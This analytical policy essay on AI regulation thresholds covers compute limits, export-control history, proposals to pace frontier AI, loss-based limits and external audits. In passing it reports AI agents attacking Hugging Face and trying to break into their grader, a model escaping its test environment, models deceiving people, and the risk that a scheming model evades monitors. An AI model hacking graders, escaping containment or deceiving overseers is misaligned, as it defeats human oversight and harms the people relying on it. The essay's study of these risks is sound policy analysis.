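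The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, according to the 2024 research that Kumar and Manning use. Growth may have slowed since then. If Vladimir Nesov's guess about the size of Anthropic's postponed run is right and nobody has trained anything larger, the largest run will have grown thirtyfold in the about three years since Gemini Ultra, or roughly threefold a year. The table is based on fourfold growth and a sixfold improvement in efficiency.

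| Time since lawmakers drew the line | Line that keeps up with the largest runs | Line that keeps catching the same capability | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 year | 4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 24 |
| 2 years | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 576 |
| 3 years | 6.4 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13,824 |

A threshold left unchanged for two years would be 16 times too low for one purpose and 36 times too high for the other. Even with the slower 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency, the correct thresholds for the two purposes would differ by a factor of 100.

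A threshold that is lowered to track a fixed capability soon covers many models. By the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data included 4 models above 10^25 operations, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, and it omitted many of the smaller ones. If the capability is dangerous, those models deserve attention, but a regulator with a staff of 30 couldn't study them all closely. The threshold could stop falling if society found other protection against the danger, such as better vaccines.

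Companies and governments already disagree about which way to revise thresholds. Anthropic wants a lower threshold in California, while France and Germany pushed to raise the European one to ease the burden on local firms, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025).

### When the leaders stop needing larger runs

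The conflict is milder if the leaders improve without using more compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, while the frontier has been rising by 0.55. Algorithms may therefore account for more than half of the progress, which fits Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models.

If the leaders' runs stayed the same size, the threshold for catching them would stay the same while the other kept falling, and after two years the two would differ by a factor of 36 instead of 576. If the leaders' runs shrank, both thresholds would have to fall. Anthropic's proposal makes sense for either purpose.

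A compute threshold is difficult to revise when the best models are not the ones trained with the most compute. Suppose one company trains a mediocre model with 3 × 10^27 operations while another trains the best model in the world with 8 × 10^25. No compute threshold could cover the second model without also covering dozens of ordinary ones. Lawmakers would need another kind of trigger, such as test results or a developer's spending.

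### The American limits on supercomputers

The US government has tried to keep a compute threshold current before. In the 1990s it required a licence to export powerful computers, because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It measured their performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the threshold changed.

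From 1996, the government sorted countries into four groups by risk. The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in the third group, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. For earlier years, it gives the general limit.

| Date of change | Computers needing a licence (MTOPS) | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Above 195 | About 2 years |
| 1994 | Above 1,500 | About 2 years |
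| January 1996 | Above 7,000 | 3½ years |
| July 1999 | Above 12,300 | 7 months |
| February 2000 | Above 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | Above 28,000 | 4 months |
| January 2001 | Above 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | Above 190,000 | 4 years, until a new measure replaced MTOPS |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, as officials followed the market. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributed one increase to continuing technological progress in the computer industry. Intel's new Itanium chip reportedly prompted the 2002 increase. One chip scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them scored about 190,000, which became the new limit.

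Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), thought officials had neglected the threshold's other purpose. The law required the president to tell Congress what military uses each new level would permit and how they would affect national security. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that the president's reports covered only some of the uses and didn't explain how they would affect security. The reports drew on a 1998 study whose authors had concluded that neither they nor the government knew enough to judge which countries could make good use of such machines.

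The officials had a reasonable excuse for raising the export limit. A limit achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere, so it has to rise as more powerful machines go on sale. But an AI safety law that requires companies to test models for dangerous abilities can still be useful when 50 companies have similar models, so the spread of a technology is a weaker reason to raise an AI threshold.

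### The six-month wait

Congress slowed the revisions after the government relaxed the limits in 1996. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons centre. In November 1997 Congress required exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. Government departments had ten days to object, and if one did, the seller needed a licence. The president could raise the notice level only after justifying the change to Congress in writing and waiting six months.

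Because of the wait, the rules were always out of date. On February 1, 2000, the administration announced that its changes of the previous July would take effect, and also announced their replacements. That August it raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. During those months, a company selling a 20,000 MTOPS machine to China didn't initially need a licence but still had to give notice, and an objection could force it to get a licence.

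With limits doubling every year, the market grew by about 40% during a six-month wait. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-596*, computer exporters supported a bill to shorten the wait, although security officials had concerns. Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. The same six-month delay would matter more for AI. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold meant to catch a fixed capability would be 2.4 times too high after six months.

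### Why the government gave up on the measure

By 2000, raising the threshold could no longer make the rule effective. Engineers were using parts that needed no licence to link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. GAO's report includes a photograph of one in India. China could buy the parts, and its engineers knew how to connect them, though running a cluster took much more work than running a supercomputer.

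The formula also overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two, because it counted simple operations that cheap chips perform in large numbers for sound and video. It understated the power of vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and matter more for weapons research.

In December 2005 the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, adopted a new formula for measuring computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine with a peak speed of 2 trillion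 operations per second therefore scores 1.8 trillion and needs an export licence, while a cluster of ordinary processors with the same peak speed scores 0.6 trillion and doesn't.

A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had already called MTOPS a poor benchmark. The government raised the MTOPS threshold six more times before replacing the measure, partly because every alternative was hard to define or required companies to reveal more confidential data. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to make it possible to change a threshold's metric as well as its value. Training compute may now be a poor benchmark too, since developers can improve a model without more training by letting it work longer on each answer.

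The 2006 rule also corrected a provision on processing licences that had stayed at 500 MTOPS through several increases because officials had repeatedly overlooked it. The same mistake could occur in an AI law that uses one number in several places, or in three state laws that copy one definition if only one state updates it.

### Ways to move the line

Lawmakers can revise a threshold themselves, let officials do it, or write a rule that changes the line automatically.

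| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Openness to lobbying | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Months to decades | High between amendments | High, at every vote | Yes, but no state has changed its 10^26 figure |
| EU delegated act | Probably six months or more | Moderate; the Commission chooses when | Moderate; governments and companies press the Commission | Power exists; Commission had not changed the figure by July 2026 |
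| California's annual assessment | Yearly advice, then new legislation | High | High, at the legislature | First assessment due by January 2027 |
| Relative threshold | Automatic | Low; depends on competitors | Low once the fraction is set | In no AI law in force |
| Scheduled steps | Automatic | Very high | High at the start, and again before each step | Car exhaust limits, but no AI threshold |
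| Expiry date | Fixed by the date | Low near the date | High before each renewal | US export law, but no AI threshold |

Legislatures can act quickly. New York amended its RAISE Act nine months after passing it, though the amendment changed which models counted and kept the figure of 10^26. But Congress kept the same fuel economy standard for cars for about two decades while engines improved. If a legislature does nothing, the old number stays in force, so whoever benefits from it only has to prevent a vote.

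California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition of "frontier model" so that it keeps applying to models at the frontier, but the department can only advise. A published recommendation would make it more awkward for legislators to ignore an outdated threshold, and developers would know a year or so ahead how it might change.

In Europe, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by three months.

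Those two reasons support opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers build a given model with less compute, which suggests lowering the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold, which suggests raising it. The reference to the state of the art and California's instruction to its department both suggest that the threshold should move with the frontier. Neither requires officials to keep covering capabilities that were dangerous when the law passed.

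The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments on an update that September. By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, even though experts and governments had urged one, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was still 10^25 as of July 27, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The delay is understandable, because raising the threshold to 10^26 to please France and Germany would have ended automatic coverage of some of that year's best models.

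Any official process takes time, so it helps to set a threshold for where the technology is expected to be. When the Wassenaar countries set a separate limit for software and technical know-how in 2005, they based it on the chips that manufacturers expected to be producing by the end of 2007. If a regulator reviews an AI threshold once a year, and the compute needed for the capability it tracks falls sixfold a year, the regulator could divide the current correct value by 2.4. The threshold would then start the year 2.4 times too low and end it 2.4 times too high, whereas one set at the current correct value would end the year six times too high.

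### Lines that move by themselves

Kumar and Manning suggest how a relative threshold could work. At the start of each quarter, the regulator notes the largest training run so far, and for the next three months the law covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run is 2 × 10^27 operations in January, the threshold through March is 2 × 10^26.

A threshold set at a fraction of the largest training run should catch a fairly steady number of models each year. The median forecast is 14 to 16, though the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 35. The forecast is 6 to 8 if the threshold is about a third of the largest run, and 20 to 24 if it is about a thirtieth. The counts for past years were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, even though the largest run grew more than a hundredfold over those years. A regulator could plan its staffing around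 numbers like these.

But developers can't plan as easily, because the line depends on what their competitors do. One enormous run could also exempt everyone else's models. If one company completed a run of 3 × 10^28, the line would jump to 3 × 10^27 and no longer cover a rival's model of 10^27. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. And because a relative line follows only large runs, it would miss a leading developer that trains with small ones, and it would stop covering a dangerous model once bigger ones raised the line above it.

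The closest a government has come to a threshold that moves with the frontier is the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration dropped the framework before companies had to comply.

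Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set a relative threshold for repeating its safety tests. A new model needed a full round of tests if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra operations, so a model trained with the same number of operations as its predecessor, but with algorithms six times as efficient, would have six times the effective compute and need testing. This catches progress that doesn't come from larger training runs. But the developer has to estimate its own efficiency gains, and the one- to fiftyfold range in Ho and colleagues' figures shows how widely such estimates can vary.

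Lawmakers could instead write future thresholds into the law, as Congress did with limits on car exhaust. Developers would know years ahead what to expect, but the schedule could be badly wrong. Suppose a law lowers the threshold sixfold a year for three years, or 216-fold. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability halves every nine months, it will have fallen only 16-fold, and the threshold will be more than 13 times too low. If the compute needed falls twentyfold a year, the threshold will be 37 times too high. A schedule would therefore work best if its steps took effect automatically unless officials changed them.

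An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit a threshold, but they may still fail to agree on a new one. The law behind the supercomputer limits expired in August 2001, and presidents kept its rules in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. If an AI threshold simply lapsed, companies that disliked it would only need to block its renewal. Lawmakers could give the industry a reason to negotiate by having a stricter threshold take effect on the expiry date.

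### How companies have revised their own lines

AI developers can change the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks much faster than a government can change a law, and they have both raised and lowered them.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only further tests | Looser |
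| March 2025 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for models that could substantially help a modest state weapons programme | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removes persuasion from the dangers it tracks with thresholds | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Its security standard no longer has to stop some employees from stealing a model | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter |
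| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise not to train more capable models until it has adequate safeguards | Looser |

Some of these changes reflect real disagreement about what is dangerous. OpenAI chose to handle persuasion through its usage rules, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for a very similar danger. Companies also learn from testing that an early threshold was vague or in the wrong place, and a framework that never changed would keep those mistakes.

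The timing of other changes is harder to defend. Anthropic relaxed its security standard about a week before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. By then it knew better than anyone what the standard would require, but it also had the strongest reason to want an easier one. A regulator that asked Anthropic for advice on the standard would have had trouble telling whether the advice reflected expertise or self-interest.

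Competition affects these revisions. In April 2025 OpenAI also said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, though it promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's standard therefore depends partly on its least careful competitor, whereas Japan's Top Runner programme based every manufacturer's standard on the best one. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping if others carried on.

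California's SB 53 only slightly limits a developer's freedom to revise its own thresholds. A large developer can loosen a threshold immediately, but must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In 1999, by contrast, a president who wanted to raise the notice level for computer exports had to justify the change first and then wait six months.

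## Should the law hold back more capable models until safeguards catch up?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. The company was worried about stopping while others carried on. A law imposing the same condition would answer that worry, at least among the developers the law can reach, because all of them would have to stop at the same point. In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI called for common limits on how fast, or how far, AI may advance.

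### How a gate differs from a deadline

A law can force technology by setting a deadline, as Congress did when it told carmakers to clean up their exhaust by 1975. A gate sets no deadline and holds back the next level of capability until the safeguard is ready, however long that takes.

Suppose a legislature worries about models that could run a whole AI research programme without human direction. It wants them monitored by a system that catches 90% of forbidden actions, but the best system today catches 70%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the law demanded 90% from January 2029 and a developer built such a model in mid-2027, the model would run for eighteen months without the required monitoring. If nobody built one until 2031, companies would have paid for two years of monitoring that they didn't yet need. A gate avoids both mistakes because the requirement takes effect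 when a model gains the ability, provided that somebody can tell when that happens. If nobody is ready in time, a gate also harms the public less than enforcing the 1975 exhaust limits would have, because existing AI models stay on sale.

How strongly a gate pushes a company to improve its safeguards depends on whether the model or the safeguard would otherwise be ready first. Suppose a developer could build the new model in 12 months. Its safety team needs 36 months to reach 90%, or 18 if the company moves many of its best researchers to that team. The gate would then delay the model by 24 months with the present team and by 6 with the larger one. If each month of delay costs $300 million in profit, the extra researchers save the company $5.4 billion. But if the model were four years away, the present team would finish in time and the gate would give the company no reason to hurry. A gate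 just above the frontier may instead stop a company that had no time to prepare.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether developers must stop before training a model, before using it internally or only before releasing it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had started to help build better AI faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

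Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

The September plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei suggested capability thresholds or limits on compute as ways to set the pace. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

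*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. By then Amodei preferred capability thresholds, run by a qualified government agency, to limits on compute. According to Kaplan, a compute limit of 10^26 operations would have missed some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

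The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new model to help build the next one. The wait would end on schedule whether or not anyone had found a way to make the model safe. But if each model has to wait 90 days before it works on its successor, there can be at most four rounds a year, however quickly AI learns to do research. Today the effect would be smaller. A developer that takes 180 days to go from one model to the next would need at most 270, and probably fewer, because its researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

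### Limits based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on what, in an interview, he called "a stopping point". In an earlier paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued for measuring progress towards it by how well a model predicts text after pre-training.

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss for a token depends on p, the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

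loss = −ln(p)

The loss is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 1.39 if p was 0.25. Pretraining loss is the average over a large amount of text that the model has not seen in training, and a better model has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. For these two tokens, the average loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, so the model was about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

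OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next group of abilities at between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%, and thinks that breakthroughs in AI training methods could come as early as 2027.

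Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss, which falls with better algorithms as well as with more compute. This gives the limit a clear advantage over one on compute, because a company couldn't stay within it simply by training more efficiently.

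OpenAI's figures also suggest that developers have little time to prepare for a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The change of pace is somewhat uncertain, because the test uses little text and OpenAI has changed how it divides text into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

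### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises these drawbacks.

The first problem is that loss misses what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of abilities. The problem is clearer in some of OpenAI's models.

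| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.88 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years, including models that reason before they answer.

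Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. In this case, they would want the model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any test text that contains a Z, since −ln(0) is infinite. It could therefore pass under any limit, however capable it was otherwise. Inspectors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

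Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to get high scores, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the system that graded them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then use them all once the limit was lifted.

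Larsen and colleagues call such a stock of unused progress an overhang. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better algorithms adds about 0.3 units of capability, while the frontier rises by 0.55 units in a normal year. A company that saved up a year of these improvements could gain more than six months of normal progress as soon as the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on algorithms, though inspectors would find ideas much harder to detect than training runs.

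They still support Pachocki's proposal. In their view, an incomplete limit gains time and can be amended, and an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the time gained. Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit with several measures would work best if any one of them could trigger it, because the 2022 chip rule failed by requiring two.

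### OpenAI's wider position and the international ceilings

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in principle on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. If such a limit were permanent, no safeguard would lift it. They also called for shared safety standards among developers, but the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, as The Rupture Brief notes.

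The strictest proposals come from people who want an international agreement. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a threshold that 19 models had exceeded by the end of 2023. Miotti and others set their limit at 10^27, which Anthropic's postponed run would exceed if Vladimir Nesov's guess that it would use 1.5 × 10^27 operations is right.

Such ceilings would weaken quickly if efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, because in a little over two and a half years developers could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^26 today. An agreement that stopped companies from building large models would probably also slow efficiency research, but nobody knows by how much.

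### What has held models back so far

OpenAI has given the clearest example of a company holding back a model that fell short of its own standards. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The standard delayed a release without stopping progress, as a release standard should. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided when a model had passed.

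*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused some training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which was long for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to improve later models.

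Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, points out that the 14-day delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. The difference shows how much less a company will do alone than it says everyone should do together. It doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, because a company that waited 90 days while its competitors didn't wait would lose much of its lead. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, although the price could have risen for other reasons.

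The US government's interventions in June 2026 were more forceful and less orderly. It used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6. ARI describes the result as licensing in all but name. Anthropic got its models back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government had not announced what level of capability would trigger a restriction or what safeguard would end one. Restrictions like these can delay a dangerous model, but they can't force much safety work because companies don't know what they have to build.

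The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, doesn't hold back any model. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

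| Proposal or action | What it holds back | What ends the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | Models past an agreed loss or other measure | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Developers; no judge named |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a new model to build the next | 60 to 90 days | The law |
| Anthropic's own wait | The same | 14 days | Anthropic |
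| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | A model that meets the company's standards | OpenAI |
| June 2026 interventions | Access to particular models | The government's agreement | The US government |
| White House Accord | Nothing | – | – |

The accord could still help the law hold back more capable models, because an auditor who checks a company's controls could also check whether it has reached a limit. Altman thinks discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals, since its signatories promised to develop common standards.

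### How would anyone know that a model is dangerous, or safe enough?

Pachocki admits that loss doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the technology, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Negotiators who chose 0.70 as the limit would be guessing, much like the lawmakers who chose 10^26 operations.

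Pachocki also notes that companies are hard to compare. Each measures loss on its own code, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can show how fast each company is improving but not which is ahead. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which makes comparison harder. Suppose one model splits a 100-character passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The second looks worse, but the total loss is 20 for both, or 0.2 per character, so evaluators can correct for this difference by measuring loss per character. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could also build a shared test fairly easily.

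The safeguard side is harder. Evaluators could test a monitoring system by telling a model to attempt forbidden actions and measuring the share the system catches. A model with its own reasons for hiding something might behave differently from one following instructions, so catching 90% would be useful evidence but not proof. Pachocki's "concrete milestone" would have to be a result of this kind. The gate would be a formality if lawmakers set the milestone too low, and it would amount to a ban if they required proof that a model is aligned, because no developer could provide that proof.

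People who disagree about gates often disagree about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks another year or two would help a great deal. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that getting the risk very low requires a slowdown of many years. On Amodei's view, a gate is a delay that most companies could survive, while on Lifland's, it would keep the most capable models out of reach for most of a decade or more.

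### What METR could check at Anthropic

A law that holds back more capable models needs somebody outside the company to check which models it applies to. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried something close to this at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, compute and the use of AI in research. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

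METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. It was very uncertain about the overall speedup and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The visit showed that outsiders can find things that a company's own report obscures. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed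 that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

But the public can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose such removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. That is much better than no disclosure, since readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

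Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of the evidence for a gate secret. If Anthropic published data proving it was close to a limit, its competitors might use the data to reach the limit sooner. A government agency could avoid this by reading the evidence in confidence, as bank supervisors do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full assessment. An agency would also have a right to enter the company, whereas METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it.

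Full access wouldn't have removed the uncertainty, however. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that recent progress was 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a law had set a limit at twice the earlier rate, an inspector could not have determined whether Anthropic had passed it. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. They could stop a company as soon as the top of the range crosses the limit, which would have stopped Anthropic at an earlier stage, or wait until the bottom of the range does, which would have let Anthropic continue.

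### Rivals abroad and open models

An American law that held back models until safeguards caught up wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If American companies were nine months ahead and the required safeguard took six months to build, they could pause and still be ahead. If it took three years, a Chinese company that didn't pause could cross the threshold more than two years before them.

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly for this reason, but thinks the American lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and notes that Amodei also supports three bills meant to slow China in other ways. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short, and would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and negotiate a slowdown between the two countries. If China refused,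 American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. It gave few details, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the suggestion wasn't "a genuine call to slow down". The delay to Anthropic's next model is some evidence against his view. It is much less clear whether an agreement with China is possible, since each government would need to verify what the other's companies were training.

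Open-weight models would limit the effect of holding back models, even within the United States. An agency could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, but it could not stop people from downloading a foreign one. A safeguard for an open model would also have to survive further training by anyone who wanted to remove it. And the longer the leading developers wait, the cheaper it becomes for others to catch up. If a dangerous model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take about 8 × 10^24 after two years, which many more developers could afford.

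A gate therefore gives society limited time, and its value depends on how people use that time. They could repair vulnerable software or improve monitoring before such models become common. Some of that work needs strong AI, and Amodei counts AI systems among the best tools for defence. A gate could let a developer use a model for closely supervised defensive work before allowing its release.

### What waiting costs

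Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, delaying more capable models will lead to deaths. A requirement to wait for safeguards does less harm than a pause of fixed length, because it ends when the safeguards are ready and people can keep using existing models.

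Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. If a year's delay costs the world $1 trillion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if the safety work done in that time cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. An estimate of ten points would justify the delay and an estimate of a tenth of a point would not, but there is little evidence for either. People who include human extinction among the possible catastrophes would use a much larger loss than $50 trillion, and would accept a long delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

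### Who writes the rule, and who may enforce it

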